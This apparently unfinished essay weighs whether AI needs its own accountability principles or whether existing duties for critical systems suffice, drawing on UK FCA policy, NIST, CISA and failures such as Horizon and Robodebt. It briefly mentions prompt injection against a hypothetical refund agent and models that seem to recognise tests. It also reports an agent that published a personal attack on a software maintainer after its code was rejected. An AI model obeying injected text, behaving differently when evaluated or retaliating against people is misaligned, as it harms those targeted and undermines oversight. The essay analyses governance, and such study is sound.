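# Does AI oversight need its own principles, or is general accountability for critical business systems enough?

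## What accountability for a critical system involves

Banks, hospitals, airlines and public agencies depend on computer systems, and over several decades they have developed ways of holding people to account for them. Each important system has a named manager and is listed in an inventory, staff test changes before they go live, and auditors check the records afterwards. Many of these organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, answer customers and carry out tasks such as paying refunds. Some people who govern these systems think AI is one more critical system under the same duties, while others think it breaks some assumptions behind those duties and needs its own principles. Much of the disagreement depends on what each side means by "accountability" and "principle".

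### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Much later writing on algorithms has adopted this definition.

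Giving an account usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, why. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally it passes judgment. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition of accountability because without them the actor is only supplying information. Fines and damaging publicity both count, and the forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman often cannot enforce a finding and relies on parliament to put pressure on a minister.

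Several things that are called accountability in discussions of AI fall outside this definition. A company that publishes documentation about a model is being transparent, which helps a forum, but no particular body has to examine the documents, and the company doesn't have to answer questions about them. A spending limit or a manager's order is a form of control, which directs conduct in advance. It becomes part of the accountability relation only when someone has to justify it to others.

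In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the same relation to AI by having a responsible party answer for the system. The forum might be a manager who reviews developers' work, a stakeholder group that commissions an audit and publishes the results, or a regulator. Kun adds a step, an update to the AI, reasoning that sanctions are only a means to better future behaviour.

### What makes a system critical

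A system is critical if its failure would seriously harm the organisation, its customers or the public. This depends on how the system is used rather than on its technology, so a spreadsheet can be more critical than an advanced AI model.

UK financial regulation contains a more detailed version of this idea. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, applies its resilience rules to "important business services". According to Financial Reporter's *FCA issues final set of rules to improve operational resilience*, these are, broadly, services whose disruption could cause clients intolerable harm or endanger the financial system. Internal processes such as payroll do not count, even if a firm's resilience depends on them. Firms must keep each important service within an impact tolerance, which the FCA's *Building operational resilience* describes as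 the first point at which disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or put market integrity at risk. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2024) lists factors that include clients' loss of access, the spread of trouble to other firms, damage to the confidentiality or integrity of data, and the combined effect of several services failing together.

A system that keeps running but produces wrong results can do as much harm as one that stops, and staff may take longer to notice. The word "disruption" suggests a service that stops, but for AI, wrong results are often the more worrying failure.

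### One lender, three systems

A hypothetical consumer lender depends on three systems. A payments ledger records every loan, repayment and fee. A credit-scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. An AI agent reads each refund request, looks up the customer's account, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff. An error in the ledger could corrupt every customer's balance. A poor scoring model could turn away good applicants or approve loans that people cannot afford. The agent could pay refunds that the lender does not owe, or refuse refunds that it does. How critical the agent is depends partly on the lender's choices, such as the largest refund the agent may pay without human approval.

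The ledger is ordinary software, in which people wrote out the behaviour as explicit rules. If it charges a late fee a day early, an engineer can look for the faulty rule, correct it and rerun the same case. Large programs still surprise their makers, especially when they interact with other programs.

The credit-scoring model is a predictive model, a statistical or machine-learning system that turns data into an estimate. People choose the question, the past loans to learn from, the type of model and the measure of success, and a training procedure then fits the model to the data, so nobody writes the rule that decides a given application. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) describe this pipeline in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and point out that different groups of people often handle different stages. Some error is normal, and developers distrust a model with perfect accuracy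 because it has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. Chance also affects performance. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the order of the training examples made a tumour-detection model perform differently.

A generative model is trained on very large amounts of data and produces text, code or images for many purposes. Its developer, usually another company, determined most of its behaviour before the lender bought access. The lender steers it with documents and plain-language instructions, and small changes in wording can change the result. The same request may also produce different answers, because these models commonly choose each piece of text partly at random. Cooper and colleagues noted an early form of the problem in BERT, a language model that Google released for others to adapt. Harm can arise when the general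 design of such a model does not suit its specific use.

Agents are generative models connected to tools, so they can act as well as answer. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI that carries out defined tasks within set boundaries with agents that pursue open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention. The refund agent is a modest example, but its behaviour in each case still depends on the model, the lender's instructions, the tools it can reach and the customer's message. That message may contain text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. A mistake by the agent also has greater consequences than a badly worded reply, because it becomes a payment in the ledger.

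### Five questions

A forum that holds the lender to account can put the same five questions about all three systems:

- Can we see it? The lender needs to know that the system exists, where staff use it and what it did in a particular case.
- Can we trust its data? Someone should be able to show where the data came from and why they are accurate enough for this use.
- Can we explain its results? A customer, a manager or a court may want reasons for a decision in a form they can examine and dispute.
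- Who owns it? A named person should answer for the system and have the authority to change it or switch it off.
- Are its controls in proportion to the risk? Testing, approval of changes, access limits and monitoring should be stricter where a failure would do more harm.

None of these questions is specific to AI, and an auditor could have asked them about a mainframe, but they may be harder to answer for some systems than for others.

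### Barriers older than current AI

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding as organisations handed important tasks to computers. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a 2022 paper she co-wrote, concludes that these barriers remain and that machine learning makes them harder to overcome.

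The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can say whose fault a failure was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors played a part, but so did inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any one person. The entry also cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, where investigators again found a mixture of design, training and organisational failings. In both cases the problem arose without machine learning. According to Cooper and colleagues, machine learning lengthens the chain of contributors, since a firm may build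 on a pre-trained model that is itself the work of many hands. They still regard tracing harm along that chain as a technical challenge that people can meet.

A forum does not always have to trace who did what. Bovens describes four approaches: the forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. He considers the individual approach the fairest, but it is also the hardest to apply when many people contributed, which helps to explain why courts and regulators often pursue the organisation.

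Nissenbaum objected to the word "bug" because it makes a programmer's error sound like a natural hazard. Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because some error is inherent in a statistical model. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If a patient complains about a missed tumour, the developers can call it a bug. If the patient rejects that answer, the developers can reply that the model is performing exactly as promised, and so put the blame on the system. That reply leaves out the people who decided that 94% was good enough. Someone also accepted the error rate of the lender's scoring model, and a forum can ask that person why.

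People are tempted to blame the computer because it is often the immediate cause of harm. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a bullet, which helps cause a shooting but has no intentions. Calling systems "intelligent" strengthens the temptation, and mathematical arguments can too. When critics said Northpointe's criminal risk-assessment tool was racially biased, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. This drew attention away from the company's own choice among those definitions.

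Ownership without liability means that companies claim full property rights in software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does. Cooper and colleagues find this in AI vendors that cite trade secrecy to refuse independent audits, and in manufacturers that blame the user. Liability differs from accountability because a company can compensate a victim without anyone explaining what went wrong. Nissenbaum advised keeping the two separate, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

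The history of algorithmic fairness research suggests that these barriers can weaken. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for discriminatory results and correct them, rather than treat them as an unavoidable property of machine learning. The excuse that such results were unavoidable then lost some of its force.

Nguyen and colleagues think the word "barrier" is too hopeful. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 conditions under which, they argue, no effort can produce accountability unless the arrangement changes. They found 17 of the 20 in public material about OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular programming library, after code it had submitted was rejected. Its operator remained unidentified for more than a week.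 Philosophers discuss related cases as "responsibility gaps", and this one shows that an agent can act in public without anyone visibly responsible for it. But such arrangements can be changed. The lender chose its refund agent, gave it access to accounts and can withdraw that access. The OpenClaw agent lacked an identifiable owner, which is a long-standing requirement.

### Principle, control and evidence

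Claims that AI "changes accountability" can be about at least three things: principles, controls, and evidence. A principle, such as "every critical system has an owner", states what someone must answer for. A control, such as an approval step, puts a principle into practice. Evidence, including test results and logs, shows whether the control works. AI may change one of these without changing the others.

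A principle such as "no money leaves the lender without authority" applies unchanged to the ledger and to the refund agent. In the ledger, the control might be a rule that large payments need two approvals, which a tester can check by attempting one with a single approval. For the agent, a written instruction to refuse large refunds is a weak control, because a cleverly worded message may get round it. The lender would do better to enforce the limit in ordinary software that the agent cannot alter, and test it as it would any other software. Whether the agent makes the right decisions below the limit is harder to establish. One successful test shows little, so staff need many varied trials and regular samples of real cases. AI changes the control and much of the evidence here, but not the principle. The principle would change only if its wording no longer made sense for AI, or if AI created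 something to answer for that no existing duty covers.

The contrast between AI and ordinary software is easy to exaggerate. In The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (2022), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll points out that no technical test can prove a program free of security vulnerabilities, so its makers have to argue that it is secure by explaining how they designed and built it. Kroll also warns against relying on single controls. A smoke detector protects a building only if there is an evacuation plan and a fire service that responds, and an AI control likewise needs staff, training and maintenance.

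People who seem to disagree about AI are often addressing different questions. TechTarget's *AI doesn't have a trust problem. Your data does* reduces the matter to where a decision originated, who is responsible for it and whether it created value. An AI engineer whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed said that in traditional software you can find that "line 300 in a specific file caused the problem", whereas in probabilistic systems it is difficult to point to anyone as accountable. The article is mainly about what a firm must answer for, while the engineer is mainly talking about the evidence available for an answer. Both can be right up to a point, since the lender can name the owner of its scoring model even if nobody can name the line that turned an applicant down. But the engineer concludes that because causes are hard to trace, it is hard to hold anyone accountable. That does not follow,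 because the owner can still be asked to justify using a model whose individual decisions nobody can trace.

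## The view that general accountability is enough

People who hold the general accountability view think existing duties for critical systems also cover AI, if organisations apply them properly. A forum can ask the owner of any system to justify its use, whatever technology it contains. On this view, a second set of duties would add cost and confusion without adding protection. Few of these people claim that AI is safe. Several think organisations use it carelessly, and want those organisations to meet the duties they already have.

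### A regulator that declined to write AI rules

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes this position. "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI," it tells firms, because existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks. The two most relevant here are the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (Senior Managers Regime). The Consumer Duty requires firms to design products that meet their target customers' needs and offer fair value, to communicate in a way that meets customers' information needs, and to support them. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals personally answerable for defined areas of a firm.

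Duties of this kind specify results and let the firm choose the method. If the lender's refund agent denies a customer a refund that the lender owes, the lender has failed that customer just as if a clerk had done it, and the regulator can act without deciding whether the agent counts as AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises the FCA's reasoning similarly, saying that many of the risks people associate with AI are not unique to it, so rules that target outcomes can deal with them.

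The FCA's other reason is that AI moves so fast. It believes that relying on existing frameworks is therefore the best way to support growth and competitiveness in the UK. City AM's *FCA doubles down on AI testing over regulation* reports that Charlotte Clark, the FCA's director of cross-cutting policy and strategy, told a conference that focusing on outcomes meant the FCA did "not have to rewrite rules every time a new technology emerges".

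This is a good argument against detailed rules. A rule written for credit-scoring models might require firms to record each retraining, but that would do little to track changes in a refund agent whose behaviour can change when its supplier updates the model or when someone at the lender rewords an instruction. It is a weaker argument against new principles, because a broad principle need not mention any technique and so would go out of date more slowly.

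Firms still face supervision. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, advises clients that the FCA expects them to manage AI through existing frameworks and that they should be able to produce evidence of how their governance works in practice. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA holds that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when a firm has outsourced the system.

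The FCA told MPs that its approach is technology-neutral, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. Critics doubt this. A newspaper article, City AM's *The FCA's refusal to regulate AI*, points out that the FCA already has specific rules on algorithmic trading, cloud outsourcing, social media and IT security, and asks why AI should be different. That is a fair objection to the claim of neutrality, but the examples do not show that AI needs its own principles. The rules on algorithmic trading, for instance, require a firm to be able to cancel all its open orders at once. This control is designed for one technology, but it serves the general duty to have adequate systems.

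### The Treasury Committee's criticism and the FCA's reply

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, objected that the regulators were too passive. It opened an inquiry in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six large AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January 2026. Jones (2026), in *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*, quoted its central finding that by waiting to see what happened, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were "not doing enough" and were exposing the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

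Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the Committee asked the FCA to explain, before the end of 2026, what the consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand the AI in their areas. The Committee also asked the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests for market shocks that automated systems might trigger.

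The request for guidance fits the general view because it seeks clarification of existing duties. The stress tests are harder to fit. Every firm could manage its own systems properly and the market could still suffer if many of those systems reacted to the same event in the same way, an outcome for which no single owner is accountable. But financial regulators already run stress tests on banks for much the same reason, so the gap is between firm-level and market-level duties and existed before AI. The FCA's Mills Review later called the UK framework a "credible foundation" while predicting mismatches as AI becomes more autonomous, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

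Financial firms also complained. They liked the FCA's promise not to write AI rules but found it difficult to work out how existing rules applied in new situations, according to Latham & Watkins lawyers in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Members of TheCityUK, a financial services industry group, asked for clarity about particular uses, especially where supply chains include unregulated technology providers. In TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, some members favoured non-binding examples, while others wanted clarification only where evidence showed a clearly defined problem. Relying on existing rules also does not always reduce the amount of material firms have to read. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with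 its own mandate and legal tools.

The FCA promised more guidance after the Committee's report, and on 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. The publication draws its examples from supervision, contact with industry and schemes such as AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's support and oversight. The FCA already publishes examples of good and poor practice in other areas of supervision, as FOW (2026) noted when the regulator announced its plans in June.

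The examples fall into three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that "overreliance" on AI providers is one of the FCA's concerns. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomed the guide in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. He thought the guide mattered most where AI informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers, and said firms would have to distinguish between uses and choose controls for each.

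All three areas would apply to a system without AI. Whether an AI agent or a clerk handles refunds, the lender must treat customers fairly, put someone in charge, and have a way to keep paying refunds if a supplier fails. Overreliance on suppliers is an old problem in outsourcing, although AI can make suppliers harder to check. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA engaged with about 140 firms during 2025 and reported that the firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fitted their own risk frameworks. The FCA did not add any new expectations when it published this finding.

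Some of the FCA's other expectations apply only to systems that learn from data. WilmerHale lists an understanding of where training data came from and of "drift", a model's loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from those in its training data. The lender's ledger has no training data, so it cannot drift in this way. But both items help a firm show that its data suit their purpose, which an auditor could also demand of the ledger. In the previous section's terms, they are new controls and evidence for an existing principle.

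Five weeks after the guide, the FCA published separate expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA did not change who is accountable. It reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). But the FCA, which treats AI as one more technology, had now decided that one kind of AI needed its own page. If the page only interprets existing duties, it is consistent with the view that general accountability is enough. The decision to publish it also suggests that firms could not have worked out everything they needed from those duties alone.

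Some evidence suggests that the duties are not yet working well. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to take a tougher line on failings in the use of AI that it has found at more than 200 firms. The firms may have neglected clear duties, as a supporter of the general view would argue, in which case enforcement would help. If they instead did not know what the duties required, as a critic would argue, the FCA would also need to write more specific guidance.

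### AI as software

In the United States, the argument has come from computer security specialists. Lai and Spring made it in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, an August 2023 blog post for their employer, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's critical infrastructure. They criticized the "mysticism" surrounding AI and stated that AI is a type of software. They argued that its makers should therefore treat customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life, and ship products that are secure without extra settings or cost.

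Lai and Spring want AI developers to give vulnerabilities the same kind of public identification numbers as other software flaws, and to list models and their data in a "software bill of materials", an inventory of a product's components. They also want programs that open model files to guard against hidden code. In their view, AI engineers have skipped such routine work and built up "technical debt", meaning shortcuts that someone must fix later.

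They concede that some problems will remain. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a model misclassifies it and a car responds wrongly. They accept that this differs in practice from the bad inputs that ordinary programs are written to reject, even if the idea is similar. Data management also differs. But they think AI-specific problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because until then an attacker who wants to change a model's output can break into the computer that runs it.

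That reasoning was developed with image classifiers in mind, and it fits the lender's refund agent less well. Any customer can send the agent a message, so an attacker can use prompt injection without breaking into anything, and the model may be the easiest way in. The reasoning also concerns only attackers, but an agent can misread an honest request. The lender should still fix its ordinary security flaws, but it cannot wait until that is done to deal with the model.

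CISA has consistently taken the same view. In October 2023, CISA and its international partners extended their secure-by-design advice to makers of AI systems, under principles that included taking ownership of customers' security and "radical transparency and accountability" (CISA, 2023). According to its list of AI publications, CISA later presented AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as part of established methods for evaluating software.

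Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, made a version of this argument at a 1996 conference on internet law, where he said the subject made as little sense as "the law of the horse". Courts decide many cases about horses, including sales, kicks, races and veterinary care. He argued that a course collecting these cases would be shallow because students would miss the general rules of property, contract and injury that decide them. In the published paper, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, he added that lawyers tend to understand new technology badly and so risk basing the law on a mistaken picture of it.

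Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999) that studying the internet had taught lawyers a general lesson. Software, like law, can regulate behaviour, because it can make some actions impossible. A lawyer who looked only at legal rules would miss this. The exchange suggests that separate principles for AI are worth having if studying AI reveals something the general principles leave out, but not merely because AI turns up in many cases.

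Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades as organisations learned to use them. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its task requires. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation, because it often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Similarly, the lender's agent can't determine from a polite message whether a refund is due, but the lender can make it check the ledger.

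In a September 2025 follow-up, they stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Their forecast of gradual change is separate from their case for familiar controls. Someone who expects much faster change can accept every control they list and still doubt that organisations will have time to put those controls in place.

### The safety engineers' version

The writers discussed so far mostly argue that AI-specific rules are unnecessary. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West argue that such rules can make matters worse. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. Their *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) examines the use of large general-purpose models in defence and critical infrastructure. Those fields already have risk thresholds, which state how much risk of harm society will accept from a system.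 The first came from Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established methods and terms with vaguer ones that let systems into use at a lower standard.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. For a system that works continuously, its strictest level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate, a tester would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure to confirm that figure with 95% confidence from testing alone. Engineers therefore rely on simple designs, independent back-ups and analysis of how each part can fail. A developer who reports that a model answered 95% of test questions correctly has not given a failure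 rate in use, so an engineer cannot compare the result with the standard.

On this version of the view, treating AI as "normal" software means holding it to demanding existing standards. A generative model that cannot meet the standard for a reactor's safety system should not be used in one, and nobody should write a weaker standard to allow it. The argument is strong wherever such thresholds exist. It is less useful to the lender, because no comparable standard sets how many refund requests a company may get wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to particular AI frameworks, and their objection would not apply to an AI-specific rule added to the older standards.

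### Three failures without AI

Supporters of the general view can also point out that some of the worst failures of computer systems involved ordinary software, and that in each case the organisation could not answer questions that people now ask about AI.

The best-known case is the UK Post Office scandal. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

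The Post Office could not show that Horizon's data were accurate enough to support a prosecution. Sub-postmasters could not see what had happened inside the system and got no explanation they could examine. The law made this worse because courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

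Australia's Robodebt scheme failed mainly because of its data. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to find supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals, so the scheme divided each total by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost the job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If that person had claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported no income, the scheme would flag an overpayment and leave the person to disprove it. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

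The calculation was simple enough to do by hand, and the tax data may have been correct as yearly totals, but they were wrong for this use. Ownership also failed. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and in 2023 a royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials who let the scheme start and continue.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had trouble with visibility and proportionate controls. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a technician had installed new trading code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived, that server kept sending orders to the market because the old function no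 longer registered when an order had been filled. Knight made about four million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had the job of acting on them. No second person had to check the installation, and no automatic limit stopped the trading. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which set off the old function on those servers too.

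### What the old failures can prove

These cases are strong evidence that opacity, unfair automated decisions and runaway behaviour existed before AI. They also suggest that ordinary discipline prevents much harm. A second check of Knight's servers would probably have revealed the missing code, and an official who asked whether yearly income suited a fortnightly test could have stopped Robodebt while it was still being planned. The lender should check who reads its agent's error messages before it writes new principles for the agent.

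The three cases are evidence that the old principles are necessary, because neglecting them led to disaster. Supporters of the general view often go further and conclude that the principles are sufficient. The cases cannot establish whether following all the principles would be enough for an organisation that uses AI, because none of the organisations followed them and none used AI. Similarly, the fact that poor maintenance causes accidents in both lorries and aeroplanes is a good reason to make airlines maintain their aircraft, but it is not evidence that the rules for lorries cover everything that can go wrong in flight.

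The cases also give some reason to doubt the general view. The Post Office had a board, auditors and lawyers, yet its prosecutions went on for well over a decade. If existing accountability failed for that long with ordinary software, an organisation has reason to worry about relying on it for systems that are harder to inspect. Supporters can reply that the Post Office did not apply the duties it had, and would have neglected new principles too. This reply fits Knight, which the SEC fined under a market access rule that was already in force. It is weaker for Horizon, because the existing rules included a bad one, the presumption that computers work properly. But the sensible remedy is to change that presumption for all computer evidence, which would reform general accountability rather than add a principle for AI.

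A different kind of case would count against the general view. In such a case, an organisation would answer all five questions well by existing standards, but serious harm would still follow because AI had broken an assumption behind those standards. For example, testers assume that a system will behave in use much as it did in the test, and managers assume that a program cannot work around the limits they set. Anyone who proposes a new principle for AI should be able to name the assumption that fails and explain why a better control would not fix the problem.

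## The view that AI needs principles of its own

Supporters of separate principles for AI think that several assumptions behind existing duties do not hold for it. Those duties developed around machines and programs that people designed for a purpose, and they rely on parts of that design process. If AI lacks those parts, an organisation can carry out every duty and still get little of the usual protection.

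### Four assumptions behind existing duties

Existing duties are based on the assumptions that someone specified the system's behaviour, that tests predict how it will behave in use, that it has a limited purpose, and that it behaves the same whether or not it is being checked.

An engineer checks the lender's ledger against a specification, which might state that a late fee is due on the 31st day. The refund agent is only partly specified, by the lender's instructions. Suppose a widow asks for a refund on her late husband's account and those instructions do not mention bereavement. An ordinary program would probably reject the case or apply the wrong rule, and an engineer could find out why. The agent will produce a plausible answer that nobody at the lender decided on. The lender can still file a complete, approved document about the agent, but the document covers only some of what the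 agent does.

Tests of ordinary software work because a few well-chosen cases can stand for many. For the ledger's two-approval rule, a tester can try payments just below, at and just above the limit, and read the code to confirm that nothing else affects the rule. Nobody knows how to group a generative model's inputs this way, because two messages with the same meaning can get different answers. The lender therefore has to treat its tests as a sample. If the agent handles 300 test requests without an error, the lender can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, provided that real requests resemble the test requests. At 50,000 requests a year, that still allows for almost 500 wrong decisions. Passing every test would satisfy a duty to test, but it is much weaker evidence of reliability for the agent than for the ledger.

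An inventory records what each system is for, and staff use that purpose to judge how much harm the system could do. This works for the ledger, which can only keep accounts, but the model behind the refund agent can also write code, give legal advice or discuss a customer's debts. A customer who asks the agent whether to declare bankruptcy may get an answer, even though the lender assessed the agent only for refunds.

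Auditors also assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not they are inspecting it. Ordinary software can violate this assumption. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test. But people at Volkswagen wrote that software, so investigators had a deliberate act to look for and people to hold responsible. Some generative models show signs of recognising tests although nobody programmed them to, so test results could mislead the lender without anyone intending it.

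The four assumptions hold better for some AI systems than for others. Nobody wrote the rule that the credit-scoring model applies, but the model has one purpose, it cannot detect an audit, and statisticians have long experience of estimating the errors of such models. The refund agent puts all four assumptions in doubt. The argument for separate principles is therefore much stronger for generative models and agents than for AI in general.

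Its force also depends on how the duties are worded. A firm can easily satisfy a rule such as "test every change before release" with tests that show little. The FCA's Consumer Duty is harder to satisfy with such tests because it concerns results for customers. Supporters of distinct principles can reply that a duty about results often takes effect only after the harm. That may be tolerable for a refund error, which the lender can correct, but not for a failure that kills people. Managers also need to know in advance how much evidence is enough, and a duty about results may not specify this.

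### NIST's list of differences

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave this view some official support in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. Its summary describes the risks of AI systems as "in many ways unique", and Appendix B lists 14 risks that are "new or increased" compared with those of traditional software. Many of these risks also apply to the statistical models that banks used long before current AI, such as simple credit scorecards, and some apply to large ordinary programs.

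| Risk in NIST's list | Older statistical models | Large ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Data may not represent the context of use, the correct answers may be unavailable, and bias may result | Yes | Partly: programs also process unsuitable data |
| Dependence on large, complex training data | Yes, with less data | No |
| Changes during training may fundamentally alter performance | Partly: analysts can compare versions more easily | Partly: a small change to code can have large effects |
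| Data go stale or lose their original context | Yes | Partly: stored data also go out of date |
| Scale and complexity, with up to trillions of decision points | No | Partly: some programs have millions of lines of code |
| Pre-trained models add uncertainty and make bias, validity and reproducibility harder to manage | Partly: banks also buy in credit scores | No |
| Failures from emergent properties of large pre-trained models are hard to predict | No | Partly: interacting programs also surprise their makers |
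| Greater power to combine data threatens privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Drift makes maintenance more frequent | Yes | No |
| Opacity and poor reproducibility | Partly: many scorecards are easy to read | Partly: outsiders often cannot inspect programs |
| Testing standards are immature, and documentation falls short of that for traditional software | No | No |
| Regular testing is difficult, as is deciding what to test | Partly | Partly |
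| Computing has environmental costs | No | Partly: large data centres predate current AI |
| Side effects are hard to predict or detect except statistically | Yes | No |

Ten of the 14 risks apply at least partly to older statistical models. For example, a scorecard fitted before a recession will misjudge applicants during it, and banks have long managed this kind of drift by monitoring and refitting their models. The risk with no real precedent in either group concerns testing standards and documentation. According to NIST, developers cannot document AI to the standard expected of traditional software "for all but the simplest of cases". This supports the claim that existing duties rely on a specification that AI lacks.

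Emergent properties, which are abilities or behaviours that appear in large models without being designed, also go well beyond anything in a scorecard. UC Berkeley researchers cited them in comments on the framework's second draft as an example of why AI can need particular approaches.

In Appendix B, NIST also found that earlier frameworks could not adequately manage harmful bias, deal with the risks of generative AI, or fully cover attacks on machine learning, such as copying a model by studying its answers. Nor could they account for the many ways into an AI system or for "off-label use", in which people apply a model to something other than its original purpose. The refund agent that gives advice on bankruptcy is an example of off-label use. But Appendix B does not mention systems that recognise when they are being tested, so it does not support the fourth part of the argument.

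NIST lists risks but does not say that each needs a new principle. Its AI framework shares features with its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. According to the AI framework's first draft, many activities for managing AI risk "are common to managing risk for other types of technology".

NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Appendix B does not mention these subjects by name, so the instruction may not change its list much. NIST has also added more specialised guidance. Its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* links to a 2024 profile of generative AI's "unique risks" and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

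NIST's other recent work offers some support for both views. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the "unique challenges" of AI incidents, but one of NIST's main plans is to update its guidelines for cybersecurity incidents. A draft that NIST announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) covers AI, cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains in a single approach to technology risk. Both announcements call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the new name but left legal definitions unchanged for now.

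### Laws for the makers of the largest models

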